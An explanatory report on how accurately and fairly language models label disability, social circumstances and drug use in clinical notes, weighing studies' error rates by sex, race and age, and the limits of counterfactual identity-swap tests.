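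The functional label also depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. If the threshold were "has any difficulty walking", the woman would count as disabled.

Most notes contain less information than this one. For example, "Multiple sclerosis, stable, review in six months" gives only a diagnosis. Liu, Garg and colleagues labelled 600 notes by hand for *Mobility Functional Status Ascertainment in Electronic Health Records using Large Language Models* (2025), and 288 of them did not mention mobility, although two-thirds of the notes came from physical or occupational therapy.

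A diagnosis is weak evidence of disability. At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Approaches to Advancing Medical Records to Address Disparities in Disability Determinations* (2024), the researcher Megan Morris described a trial that used about 300 diagnosis codes to find people with communication disabilities. About half of the people the team reached said they had no such disability. The trial could not establish whether each of them had a condition that did not affect their communication or had difficulties but rejected the label.

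Another speaker, Elham Mahmoudi, had contacted people who used wheelchairs because of a spinal cord injury. They did not consider themselves disabled and wanted to be identified as people with a spinal cord injury. If an evaluator used these people's answers as reference labels, a model that labelled them disabled would be marked wrong every time, even if it had correctly identified them as wheelchair users.

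The right definition of disability depends on its purpose. A clinic that has to book a room with a hoist needs to know that a patient uses a wheelchair, whether or not the patient identifies as disabled. V. G. Vinod Vydiswaran, who studies language processing at the University of Michigan, told the workshop that the critical first step was to document patients' need for accommodations, and to keep doing so as their abilities change.

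### Walking and using words

Most researchers ask about one ability at a time instead of using a general disability label. Earlier programs searched notes for wheelchair use and limits on daily activities, according to *A roadmap to reduce information inequities in disability with digital health*. In *Automated extraction of functional biomarkers of verbal and ambulatory ability*, Kaster, Hillis and colleagues (2025) gave GPT models patients' notes and asked, "Can the individual walk without aid?" and "Does the individual use any words?"

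The models were tested on 260 patients with cerebral palsy and 125 with rare genetic conditions that affect brain development. The reference labels came from separate assessments of the patients. Each score below is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", weighted by the number of patients for whom each was the correct answer.

| Question | Genetic conditions, best model | Cerebral palsy, best model |
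|---|---|---|
| Walks without aid | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Uses any words | 0.92 | 0.68 |

The low score for use of words in the cerebral palsy group probably has more to do with the reference labels than with the notes. For the genetic group, the assessments recorded directly whether the person used words. For the cerebral palsy group, the researchers had to convert scores from a scale of how much motor problems affect speech. They also tried a scale of how well the person communicates, with a similar result. Someone who communicates through a device might count as using words on one scale but not on the other. In the cerebral palsy group, GPT-4o's answers from psychology notes were over 90% correct, while its answers from speech therapy notes were worse than random guessing.

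Even classifying people's ability to walk required some decisions. The model counted people who used walking aids as able to walk until the researchers instructed it not to. The walking scale's criteria also vary with age, so a child at its second level counted as unable to walk without aid at age three but able to at age four.

The researchers also had to combine the answers from many notes into one label per patient. For the genetic group, they took the majority answer. For patients with cerebral palsy, a single "yes" was enough, because many of them had weekly physical therapy notes with the same copied history, which produced a large number of "no" answers. That rule suited these notes, but one mistaken "yes" can hide a patient's disability.

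### Inferring a limitation from a symptom

Liu and colleagues used Llama 3, an open model from Meta, to find mentions of five kinds of mobility and judge whether the patient was impaired in each. The model often inferred impairments that the annotation rules excluded because the notes did not mention any limitation. For example, it inferred from "right hand pain, hand swelling" that the patient had trouble carrying and handling objects. It also treated dizziness and weakness as general mobility impairments.

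The team then rescored the same answers and counted inferences as correct if it considered them clinically reasonable. The per-patient F1 for impairment rose from 0.897 to 0.948, entirely because the definition of impairment was looser. A reasonable inference can still be false. For example, many people with painful hands carry their own shopping. Patients with chronic pain would be especially likely to receive a false label.

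The model's flags were less accurate in general clinic notes than in therapy notes. With the basic instructions, 54% to 58% of the sections it flagged as mentioning walking in therapy notes did mention it, compared with 21% in general notes from a third site. Better instructions improved the average score for all five kinds of mobility at every site, but the third site still had the lowest score.

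Newer models also tend to apply too many labels. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to identify 17 kinds of signs and symptoms in 100 notes. On average, it found 92% of those in the reference labels, but only 73% of the ones it identified were in the reference labels. Some of the extra labels came from inferring a symptom from a medication or counting a symptom that had gone away. Others were apparently real symptoms that the human annotators had missed. These labels describe symptoms, so a hospital would need a further step to establish what the patient can do.

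In psychiatric records, signs of one condition can be mistaken for signs of another. Edwards, Pardiñas and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Supported Identification of Intellectual Disabilities in Clinical Free-Text Summaries*, looked for intellectual disability in summaries about people with severe mental illness. Their best automatic method, which extracted relevant phrases and then classified them, found 22 of the 29 patients whom an expert had labelled as having an intellectual disability, with no false positives among the other 285.

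That result depended heavily on the instructions. When the extraction step included a definition of intellectual disability but no worked examples, the same model's precision was at most 0.15, and it wrongly labelled about half or more of the patients without an intellectual disability. The definition listed signs such as memory problems and difficulty socialising, which are also common in schizophrenia. The researchers compared many sets of instructions on the same 314 summaries, so the best score is probably somewhat too high.

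The expert's labels were not fully reliable either. In a related genetic analysis, the team rechecked ten patients whom the expert had labelled differently from a person who read only the phrases extracted by the model. The team found no evidence of an intellectual disability in three of the seven patients the expert had labelled as having one, and clear evidence in one of the three the expert had not. With only 29 positive cases in the main test, a few such mistakes could noticeably change the model's score.

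### When the note does not mention a problem

Doctors measure disability in multiple sclerosis on a scale from 0 (normal) to 10 (death from the disease), based partly on separate scores for functions such as vision, walking and bladder control. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Derive Multiple Sclerosis Progression Assessments*, Hwang, Thomas and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to estimate these scores from 288 notes on 239 patients. They instructed the model to score a function as zero (normal) if the note mentioned none of the listed problems.

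The instruction to treat a missing mention as a sign of good health produces false negatives when symptoms are recorded unevenly. For example, if neurologists ask men about bladder problems more often than they ask women, the model will record more women as having normal bladder function. Hwang and colleagues plan to try a method that does not make this assumption.

The model's accuracy ranged from 78% for bladder and bowel function to 97% for vision. But zero was the most common score for every function, so a model could achieve high accuracy by predicting it often. With every score level weighted equally, the F1 was only 0.30 for walking and 0.72 for vision.

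The researchers also grouped the overall disability scores by how much help patients needed with walking. The model chose the right group 97.4% of the time. It was right in 98% of cases where the patient needed no help, but in only 67% of cases where the patient needed support on one side, such as a cane. The high overall figure therefore mostly reflects people with milder disability. A hospital that used these labels to find people who need walking support would miss or misclassify many of them.

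### Errors by sex, age and severity

No published study of a disability labelling model appears to report false-negative or false-positive rates by race, sex, age or type of disability. The closest study is *Estimating Functional Independence Measure Scores From Japanese Rehabilitation Notes* (Nishiyama, Mine and colleagues, 2026), which used a small open model, Gemma 2, to estimate how independently hospital patients aged 65 or over could perform 18 everyday tasks. The patients had been admitted after a stroke, a hip fracture or a spinal fracture. Each task has a score from 1 (total assistance) to 7 (complete independence).

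The model could mark a note as not containing enough information. It scored only 33.5% of the tasks that staff had scored on the same day, and 77.7% of its scores were within one point of the staff's.

The model's errors were similar in average size for women and men. They tended to increase with age among patients with strokes or hip fractures, but not among those with spinal fractures. Errors varied most clearly with how much help patients had needed with a task on admission. The table shows how far, on average, the model's scores were above (+) or below (−) the staff's.

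| Help needed with the task on admission | Stroke | Hip fracture | Spinal fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total or maximal | +0.71 | +0.76 | +0.73 |
| Moderate or minimal | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.11 |
| Supervision only, or none | −0.14 | −0.16 | −0.20 |

The model overestimated the independence of the most dependent patients. Nishiyama and colleagues suggest that this is partly because therapists describe what patients can do during a session, with support and suitable equipment, while staff score what patients usually do on the ward. Uncertain estimates also tend towards the middle of a scale, which raises low scores and lowers high ones. If a hospital used a score cutoff to decide who gets help, the overestimates would exclude some patients who need it.

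The notes also contained much less about some kinds of disability than others. For patients with hip fractures, the model could score walking or wheelchair use from 98% of physical therapy notes. It could score memory from only 4% of those notes and 10% of occupational therapy notes. Speech therapists write more about memory, but patients with fractures do not routinely see them. Someone with both a broken hip and dementia may therefore have a detailed record of the fracture but hardly any record of the dementia.

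These results measure the size of score errors, and only for tasks the model was able to score, so they do not establish whether the model is equally likely to miss disabled women and disabled men. If the model gave fewer scores for one sex, the comparison would not include the missing scores. The study has no results by race or ethnicity.

Other teams had the data for a rough comparison but did not report one. The study by Kaster and colleagues included 62 Black patients with cerebral palsy. Just over half of all the patients in the cerebral palsy group could not walk without aid, so this was probably true of about 32 of the Black patients. Each of those 32 that the model missed would add about three percentage points to the false-negative rate for Black patients, so a comparison could have revealed a large gap but not a small one. Kaster and colleagues write that the models may need further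 checks for bias before clinicians use them to make decisions.

Privacy rules can also prevent such comparisons. In *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries*, the organisations responsible for the data did not let the researchers link documents to patient identifiers. The researchers therefore could not compare the model's performance by sex, ethnicity, disability or need for an interpreter, among other characteristics.

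### Biased language about blind patients

A model that learns to recognise disability from notes may also learn how clinicians talk about disabled people. A project at Columbia University is examining this risk in the records of blind and nonblind patients with diabetes, which can cause blindness. The researchers aim to list language that shows bias against disabled people and study how this bias combines with racial and gender bias. They worry that such bias could prevent blind people from benefiting from medical AI.

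Suppose a blind patient misses doses because the pharmacy prints its instructions in small type, and the doctor writes "noncompliant with medication". If this happens often, a model trained to label blindness could learn to treat "noncompliant" as a sign of blindness. Suppose also that 50 of 1,000 patients with diabetes are blind, and that doctors call 30% of the blind patients and 10% of the others noncompliant. That makes 15 blind and 95 sighted patients. A model that relied on this word alone would label all 110 blind, be wrong about 95 of them, and miss the other 35 blind patients.

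The false positives would also be uneven if clinicians used the word more often about sighted Black patients than sighted White patients. Other groups of patients are also at risk, and Xue and colleagues warn that gender-expansive patients may be particularly vulnerable to stigmatizing language in their records.

### Disability benefits

The US Social Security Administration relies partly on medical records when it decides who receives disability benefits. In *Linking Free Text Documentation of Functioning and Disability to the ICF*, Newman-Griffis, Camacho Maldonado and colleagues (2021) applied language processing to two collections of records from benefit claims, using the World Health Organization's classification of functioning.

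Mistakes in health records can affect benefits decisions before any model processes the records. D'Sena' Warren, a speaker at the National Academies workshop, had applied for benefits and found a note from her neurologist that contradicted what she had told him. When she appealed, she learned that any change was up to him. Her claim was approved because her record mentioned the appeal and she supplied other information. A labelling model given only the neurologist's note would have repeated his version.

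Old information causes similar problems. Amanda Price of the National Institutes of Health told the workshop that outdated entries stay in patients' records and continue to influence benefit decisions. The rule that one "yes" is enough, if applied to a record covering many years, would label a patient as able to walk long after she had lost that ability. In the Japanese study, reusing a patient's last formal score was more accurate overall than using the model, with an average error of 0.65 points against 0.83. But when the patient's score had changed, reusing the old one gave an average error of 1.86 points, while the model's was still 0.83.

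Speakers in the session summarised in the National Academies' *The Health Record in Depth* (2024) called self-reported information the gold standard. One of them, Julia Adler-Milstein, had compared patients' answers about social needs, such as housing, with their records and found a vast gap. She did not think the recorded data were reliable enough to determine who was eligible for services. An evaluator for disability benefits would need to ask applicants what they can and cannot do, because some people who cannot walk would answer "no" if asked whether they are disabled.

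## Tests that change only the patient's stated identity

Most studies have too few patients in some groups to compare error rates between groups. A counterfactual test avoids this problem. The researcher changes only the patient's stated identity in a note, such as "White man" to "Black man", and runs the model on both versions. If the model reliably labels the two versions differently, the identity words must be the cause, because the rest of the note is the same. The test also doesn't need reference labels, because the researcher compares the model's two answers with each other.

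The researcher must change an identity other than the one the model is labelling. If "gay man" becomes "straight man", the label for sexual orientation should change. To test that label for racial bias, a researcher would keep "gay", change the patient's race, and check whether the model still labels him gay.

### Adding race and gender to a sentence

*Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, published in January 2024, describes an early test of this kind. Marco Guevara and colleagues in Boston trained models to find six social circumstances in cancer patients' notes: employment, housing, transport, relationships, social support and having a child under 18. Of the 154 patients in their main test set, 134 were White, eight were Black and one was Hispanic, so they could not have compared error rates by race.

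For the counterfactual test, the team instead used sentences that ChatGPT had generated. GPT-4 then added a race or ethnicity and a gender, so a "widower" became a "Hispanic widower". After a manual check, the team had 419 sentences that mentioned one of the six circumstances. Of these, 253 mentioned a circumstance that might call for extra support, such as unemployment. The team compared its fine-tuned versions of Flan-T5, an open model from Google, with ChatGPT, which it had not trained for the task.

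| What the model had to find | Sentence pairs | Labels changed, Flan-T5 | Labels changed, ChatGPT | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the six circumstances | 419 | 14.3% | 21.5% | 0.007 |
| Only those that might call for support | 253 | 9.9% | 18.2% | 0.005 |

The p-values compare the two models, so they show that ChatGPT's labels were less stable, but not that either model treated one group worse than another. The only significant difference between groups within either model was that ChatGPT changed its label more often on the first task when the added gender was female. In both models, "Hispanic" changed the most labels on the first task and "Black" the most on the second, but these differences were not significant. Guevara and colleagues suggest that the numbers may have been too small to detect differences. Each racial or ethnic group had only 84 to 113 sentences, so the test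 would probably have missed a difference of less than about 15 percentage points between two groups.

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but the test's weaknesses still matter. The team compared each altered sentence with an original that usually stated no race, so the effect of "Hispanic" is mixed up with the effect of adding any word. GPT-4 may also have changed other words, as in the example the researchers gave it to follow, where "Owner operator food truck" became "Asian woman owner operator of a food truck".

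The test also counts any change of label against the model, even if the model mislabelled the original sentence and labelled the altered one correctly. Some sentences may be so borderline that any rewording would change the label. ChatGPT changed its label for 27 of 48 sentences about social support, a category that the researchers describe as especially hard to annotate.

### Sexual orientation and religion in medical questions

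Two 2026 studies ran counterfactual tests on newer models. Both tested answers to medical questions, not labelling, so they show how identity words affect the models' answers but not how often labels would be wrong.

In *Calibrated?*, Alberto Testoni and Iacer Calixto gave nine models 2,364 medical exam questions about adult patients. They added one sentence near the end of each case, such as "The patient identifies as homosexual". They also tried "heterosexual", a comparison the Boston test lacked. The table shows three of the models, with changes in percentage points.

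| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Change with "heterosexual" | Change with "homosexual" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.4% | −2.7 | −7.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.4% | −1.4 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 89.2% | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5.1, without answer options | 69.3% | −0.6 | −3.8 |

Adding any sentence about sexual orientation causes part of the drop. For GPT-5.1, the difference between "homosexual" and "heterosexual" was significant only when the model had to write its own answer. In one such case, liver disease had caused a patient's kidney failure. After the researchers described the patient as homosexual, GPT-5.1 attributed the kidney failure to HIV, and its confidence remained high.

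The researchers also described some patients as Catholic, Muslim or atheist. They conclude that combining religion with sexual orientation does more harm than either alone, but this was not true of every model. OpenBioLLM's accuracy fell by 5.1 points when the patient was described as homosexual and Catholic, but by 7.2 points when the patient was described only as homosexual.

### Stated race compared with names

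A model may have learned to avoid biased answers when a prompt states a patient's race, but not when only a name suggests it. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested both kinds of cue on 17 models, some with several settings. The patients were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian men and women. The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give opioids.

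None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The results on 50 cases written by clinicians ruled out differences in pain ratings larger than about a quarter of a point, which is good evidence that any bias in those ratings was small. The evidence on opioids is weaker, because the least precise comparison could not rule out a gap of 16 percentage points.

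Six differences remained under a less strict correction applied to each model separately. All six occurred when the prompt stated the patient's race, and they favoured Black patients. For example, one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men. Young and Matthews suggest that training may make models especially careful when a prompt states a protected characteristic, but they did not test this.

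They also measured how often each model changed its answer when given the same prompt again. One Mistral model gave different decisions about strong opioids in 17.1% of pairs of runs with identical prompts, and in 18.8% of pairs where the stated identity differed. The 18.8% might look like strong evidence of bias without the 17.1% for comparison. The Boston study has no such baseline for ChatGPT's 21.5%. Its researchers used ChatGPT's least random setting, but models can give varying answers even then.

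An early version of the pain test failed because the cases included the patient's own pain rating, which two of the four models repeated every time. A labelling model may likewise copy "homeless" from a note regardless of who the patient is. A test made up of such clear statements would therefore show little bias, even if the model relied on race when the note was ambiguous.

The choice of names can also create a false result. With names as the only cue, Google's Gemma 3 appeared to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. Most of the gap came from one of the two White men's names. Patients called Greg Baker had an average rating of 7.67, compared with 7.77 for Todd Walsh and 7.73 to 7.83 for the other names. If Greg Baker had been the only White man in the test, the researchers might have concluded that the model favoured everyone else. These differences are tiny and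 the researchers did not test them formally, but they show why a test needs several names for each group.

### Whose names software fails to remove

Hospitals often use software to remove names from notes before sharing them. A missed name can expose the patient, and it gives a labelling model a clue to the patient's ethnicity. Xiao, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *In the Name of Fairness*, tested nine such tools by putting different names into the same 100 discharge notes. They made 16 sets of names, each with 20 first names and 20 last names, and produced 16,000 notes. To compare racial groups, they used names similarly common in the US population. They tested GPT-4 separately.

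The last column of the table shows the average gap between the share of names found in each racial group and the share for all groups combined.

| Tool | Names found | Average difference by race, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.0% | 0.1 |
| flair | 97.4% | 0.6 |
| Microsoft | 96.0% | 2.3 |
| NeuroNER | 94.4% | 4.5 |
| Amazon | 92.5% | 2.2 |
| Google | 86.9% | 2.5 |
| Philter | 79.4% | 0.0 |

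NeuroNER was one of the more accurate tools overall, but it found Asian names about 9 percentage points less often than names in general. The Amazon, Microsoft and Google services all did better on White and Hispanic names than on Black and Asian names. Equal error rates are not enough to make a tool acceptable. Philter had no racial gap, but it missed a fifth of all names, and 77% of what it marked as names were not names.

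The names the tools handled worst were often also ordinary words or place names, such as "An" and "Cleveland". This doesn't fully explain the racial gaps, which mostly persisted when the researchers used only names with other meanings. Most tools also did worse when the name did not match the gender implied by the surrounding text. Xiao and colleagues point out that some transgender and non-binary patients' records contain such mismatches.

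With 16,000 notes, the study could detect very small gaps. GPT-4's average difference of 0.6 percentage points by gender was statistically significant. But each racial comparison used only 40 first names per group, so one first name that a tool always missed could lower that group's result by up to 2.5 points.

When the researchers trained NeuroNER further on clinical notes containing names from all 16 sets, its average racial difference on a new set of test notes fell from 4.4 to 1.9 points, and it found more names overall. When they used the same kind of notes with only popular names, the difference rose to 6.5 points and the tool found fewer names.

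### What a change of identity leaves out

Real notes about different groups differ in more than the stated identity. Even after researchers deleted racial terms from nursing notes, models could often predict whether a patient was Black or White. A counterfactual test changes only the stated identity, so it cannot detect bias that comes from the other differences.

Suppose clinicians often write that a Black patient "stays with his cousin" but that a White patient in the same situation "lives with his cousin", and a model has learned to treat "stays with" as a sign of unstable housing. If the phrase appears in the notes of 30% of stably housed Black patients and 10% of stably housed White patients, those are the model's false-positive rates for the two groups. Replacing "Black" with "White" in these notes would not change any labels, so the test would find no bias.

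Researchers can apply the same method to cues other than identity, but only to cues they already suspect. For example, they have removed mentions of alcohol and smoking to test models that label drug use.

A counterfactual test can also make a problem look more common than it is. Most patients' notes in the San Francisco intensive care units never mentioned race or ethnicity, so a model's reaction to those words could affect only a minority of patients. The wording and position of the identity also matter. *Calibrated?* stated the identity in a fixed sentence, and its authors acknowledge that the effect could be larger or smaller in real notes, which describe patients in varied ways.

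### Comparing real groups of patients

Measuring errors on real notes accounts for all of these differences. Yu, Peng and colleagues did this for SODA in *Identifying Social Determinants of Health from Clinical Narratives* (2024). SODA is a program that finds 19 kinds of social and personal information in notes, including employment, education, drug use and race. They trained it on notes about cancer patients in Florida. The table gives the share of relevant passages that SODA missed and the share of its labels that were correct, counting a label as correct only if it covered exactly the right words.

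| Patients | Number | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 92 | 12.5% | 93.4% |
| Black | 41 | 9.2% | 82.7% |
| Other races | 16 | 29.6% | 79.2% |
| Men | 37 | 10.4% | 94.8% |
| Women | 85 | 13.4% | 90.5% |

The program missed less information about Black patients than about White patients, but more of its labels for Black patients were wrong. The F1 score combines both kinds of error, so it doesn't show this difference. It was 0.90 for White patients, 0.87 for Black patients and 0.75 for the "other" group, which included Asian, American Indian and multiracial patients.

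The result for the "other" group comes from only 16 patients, and Yu and colleagues give no margins of error. The test notes contained about 21 pieces of information each, so three notes in which the program missed everything would be enough to explain the difference in missed information between this group and White patients. The patient counts by race are also puzzling, because they add up to 149 although the test set had only 126 notes. The study gives good reason to test more patients from the smaller groups, but it doesn't reliably show how large the gap is.

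The team then ran the program on the records of about 26,000 patients with breast, lung or colorectal cancer. It found mentions of financial difficulty for 42% of Black patients, 30% of White patients and 28% of other patients. Clinicians may have asked Black patients about money more often, or more of them may have had financial problems. But some of the difference could come from the program's errors, because a larger share of its labels for Black patients were wrong.

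Researchers at a US epilepsy centre tested a language model that reads clinic notes and labels whether a patient is still having seizures. They compared its labels with those of human annotators and found no differences in accuracy by race, ethnicity, sex, income or health insurance. The balance of positive and negative labels was also similar across groups.

They then used the model to study 84,675 visits by 25,612 patients. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of having seizures were 1.33 times as high for women as for men, 1.53 times as high for patients with public insurance, and at least 1.22 times as high for patients from lower-income areas. Black patients had worse outcomes than White patients before adjustment, but there was no clear difference afterwards (odds ratio 1.03).

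The large number of visits makes these estimates more precise, but the sensitivity of the test for bias depends on how many notes the annotators labelled in each group. If half of all patients were having seizures, an odds ratio of 1.22 would mean a difference of only about 5 percentage points, and slightly more model errors in one group could create or hide a difference of that size. If the model were 85% accurate, researchers would need about 1,000 annotated notes from each group to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point gap in accuracy. With 100 notes from each group, they would probably miss any gap smaller than about 14 points.

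## False alarms and missed cases in drug-use labels

Unlike sexual orientation, disability and ethnicity, drug use is something a person does and may stop doing. It is included here because it is heavily stigmatized and has some of the clearest published error rates by group. Checks of error rates by group are uncommon even for drug use. According to *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management*, they have progressed furthest for opioid use disorder.

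If a model misses a patient's drug use, staff may not offer treatment that could save the patient's life. *A fairness framework for natural language processing in substance use disorders* (Zhu, Mitragotri and Tamang, 2026) puts overdose deaths at nearly 70,000 in the year to December 2025 and describes growing interest in using language processing to find patients at risk.

### Drinking and smoking as shortcuts

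*Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (Sakib, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models infer drug use from mentions of alcohol or tobacco. It used the social history sections of notes from MIMIC-III, the Boston intensive care database. Annotators had already labelled these sections for all three substances. The models first picked out any words about drugs, then answered a multiple-choice question about whether the patient had current, past or no drug use. An answer of "current" or "past" was a false positive if the annotators had found no drug use or couldn't tell.

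Given instructions but no examples, the main model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrongly reported drug use in 66.2% of notes that documented drinking and 28.8% of notes that did not. It made the same error in 61.1% of notes that documented smoking and 29.8% of notes that did not.

Many of the patients who drank also smoked, so these comparisons overlap. The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of notes (66.2% is 96 of 145, for example), which makes it possible to separate drinking from smoking. The table shows the resulting false-positive rates for the 367 notes without documented drug use.

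| Model and instructions | Neither substance (146 notes) | Smoking only (76) | Drinking only (59) | Both (86) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, no examples | 19% | 47% | 56% | 73% |
| Llama 70B, three examples | 8% | 20% | 44% | 51% |
| Llama 70B, up to eight examples | 6% | 20% | 54% | 40% |
| Llama 70B, warning | 2% | 12% | 34% | 45% |
| Llama 70B, step-by-step reasoning | 2% | 16% | 32% | 35% |
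| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 2% | 32% | 20% | 41% |
| Qwen 72B, three examples | 46% | 49% | 71% | 57% |

Without examples, Llama 70B was almost four times as likely to report nonexistent drug use when a note documented both drinking and smoking as when it documented neither. By contrast, Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, was mostly just too prone to report drug use. It wrongly did so in nearly half of the notes that documented neither drinking nor smoking, and its overall error rate was the same whether or not the patient smoked.

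To test whether the words caused the errors, the researchers removed mentions of alcohol and ran the models again. Llama 70B's false-positive rate in the drinkers' notes fell from 66.2% to 55.2%, so the mentions had an effect. But the rate in the other notes also fell, from 28.8% to 25.2%, so the gap between the two sets shrank only from 37 to 30 percentage points.

Smoking probably explains part of the remaining difference. Of the 145 drinkers' notes, 86 also documented smoking, compared with 76 of the other 222. Sakib and colleagues report no test in which they removed mentions of both alcohol and smoking. The deletions may also have left clues. Deleting only "alcohol" from "Patient occasionally uses alcohol", for example, leaves words that sound like a remark about drugs. Sakib and colleagues don't say how much of the surrounding text they deleted.

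### Instructions that reduce false positives

Changing the instructions helped more than deleting the mentions. The most effective version told Llama 70B to read the note, identify the relevant information, consider the examples, explain its reasoning and then answer. This cut the false-positive rate in drinkers' notes to 33.8%. Some of the improvement came from the three worked examples in the instructions, which had reduced the rate to 48.3% on their own.

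A warning was nearly as effective, with a rate of 40.7%. It told the model never to assume that one behaviour implies another, to extract only what the note states explicitly, and to answer "none" or "not mentioned" if the information was missing. Giving the model up to eight examples instead of three made little difference (45.5%). Fine-tuning a much smaller version of Llama on notes from the same database reduced its rate from 73.1% to 32.4%.

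Even with the best instructions, the model wrongly labelled about a third of the drinkers who had no documented drug use. Sakib and colleagues also report only false-positive rates, which would be zero for a program that always answered "none". Their results therefore don't show whether the instructions made the models miss more real drug users. For example, a model told to extract only explicit statements might ignore "track marks on both arms".

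These models date from 2024, and many newer ones reason before answering without being told to. The shortcut may be weaker in the newer models, but the published results don't include a test of this.

### The gap between men and women

Llama 70B, prompted without examples, labelled drug use in the notes of patients who drink alcohol with a false-positive rate of 71.2% for men and 53.7% for women. Sakib and colleagues conclude that models inappropriately use a patient's gender as a signal of drug use.

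Judging from the percentages, the comparison included about 104 men and 41 women. With so few notes, the 95% interval for the 17.5-point gap runs from about 0 to 35 points, so the true gap could be almost zero or twice the size measured. The gap in smokers' notes was 15.8 points, with an interval from about 0 to 32, but it adds little independent support because many of the same notes are in both comparisons.

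Across all 367 notes combined, Llama 70B wrongly labelled 101 of 199 men (51%) and 59 of 168 women (35%), a gap of 16 points with an interval of about 6 to 26. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, but the model could have produced it without using gender. About 52% of the men's notes documented drinking, compared with 24% of the women's. If the model's error rate had depended only on whether a note documented drinking, the overall rates for men and women would still have differed by about 10 points, so the alcohol shortcut could account for most of the gap.

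The rest might come from the patient's sex or from other differences between men's and women's notes. A counterfactual test that changed only "he" to "she" could help separate these explanations, but the researchers did not run one.

Adding three examples to the instructions reduced Llama 70B's overall false-positive rate from 51% to 35% for men and from 35% to 16% for women, but the gap between them grew slightly, from 16 to 19 points. A hospital that looked only at the average improvement would not notice the wider gap.

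Sakib and colleagues write that the sex gap persists across models, but Qwen's results do not show it. In notes on drinkers, Qwen's false-positive rate was higher for women (68.3%) than for men (60.6%). That reversal could be due to chance, since the interval for the difference runs from 25 points higher for women to 9 points higher for men. Across all the notes, Qwen wrongly labelled 54% of men and 52% of women. The evidence for a sex gap therefore comes from versions of Llama.

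The paper also reports a gap between women and men for notes that document both drinking and smoking, but those figures contain an error. Llama 70B's false-positive rate is 73.3% overall, 81.8% for women and 84.6% for men. An overall rate cannot be lower than the rates for both sexes, so the three figures cannot all come from the same set of notes.

### Older patients who had injected drugs

In another hospital, a similar model produced almost no false positives but missed many older patients. In *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs*, Goodman‐Meza, Martinello and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 the discharge summaries of 859 infectious-disease patients in Sydney. A reviewer had found current or past injecting drug use in 149. The model missed 27 of these patients and wrongly labelled one of the other 710 as having injected drugs.

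Among patients who had injected drugs, the model missed 13 of the 28 aged 52 or older (46%), compared with 14 of the 121 younger patients (12%). The older group is small, but the 95% interval for the gap is about 15 to 54 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The model missed past injecting more often than current injecting, frequently because the summary referred to it indirectly. Older patients may be more likely to have stopped years ago, which would explain some of the gap, but the study doesn't break down the missed cases by both age and time of use.

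The false-negative rate was 15% for women and 20% for men. It was 11% for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients and 20% for non-Indigenous patients. Differences this small could easily be due to chance in a study of this size.

In Goodman‐Meza and colleagues' study, the model labelled 42% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients as people who inject drugs, compared with 12% of non-Indigenous patients. They report that the share was lower for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients, but they misread a fairness measure. The figure they cite, 0.579, is the share of these patients who did not get the label. The reviewer labelled 46% and 15% of the two groups, so most of the difference was already in the summaries. Still, if staff treated labelled patients with suspicion, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients would be affected far more often.

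False positives were much more common when the model answered more detailed questions. About 44% of its labels for current injecting were wrong, always because the summary did not explicitly mention current use. For misuse of prescription opioids, 73% were wrong, mostly because the model counted opioids that doctors had prescribed for pain. Patients with painful disabilities are therefore probably at particular risk of being falsely labelled as misusing opioids.

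### Missed opioid misuse by race

*Bias and fairness assessment of a natural language processing opioid misuse classifier* (2021), an older audit, provides the clearest comparison by race. The auditors examined a program that read hospital notes and flagged patients who might need help with opioid misuse. They used two datasets from different health systems, with 1,000 and 53,974 hospital encounters, and compared false-negative rates because patients the program missed might not be offered help.

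In *External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier*, Afshar, Sharma and colleagues (2021) had previously tested the program on almost the same patients as those in the larger dataset. The reference labels came from screening questions that staff asked at admission.

The audit estimated uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples of patients from the dataset, allowing the same patient to appear more than once, and recalculating the error rate for each sample. The middle 95% of these rates forms the interval. The false-negative rates in the table below come from Tipton, Leas and Flores (2023), *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health*. The table's intervals are approximations calculated from the number of cases in *External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier*, so they may differ slightly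 from the bootstrapped ones.

| Group | Patients who reported opioid misuse | Share missed | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 336 | 32% | 27% to 37% |
| White | 196 | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Hispanic | about 28 | 17% | 7% to 35% |
| Other | at most 68 | 33% | at least as wide as 23% to 45% |

The program missed opioid misuse in Black patients almost twice as often as in White patients. The gap is 15 points, with an approximate interval of 8 to 22 points, so the evidence for it is much stronger than for the sex gap in drinkers' notes. The result for Hispanic patients is far less certain. The dataset had nearly 54,000 encounters, but so few Hispanic patients reported opioid misuse that their true false-negative rate could be as high as that of Black patients.

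The Black patients whom the program missed also had higher risk scores for readmission and death than the White patients it missed, and a higher risk score for death than the Black patients it found. Failing to offer them treatment could therefore be especially harmful.

The auditors found that "heroin" and "substance abuse" were among the words that most influenced the program in every group. The program therefore seems to have used similar evidence for Black and White patients, but this evidence may have appeared less often in Black patients' notes. Because the reference labels came from patients' answers, the published rates don't show how much of the gap came from uneven recording in the notes and how much from misreading them.

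### How recalibration can reduce missed cases

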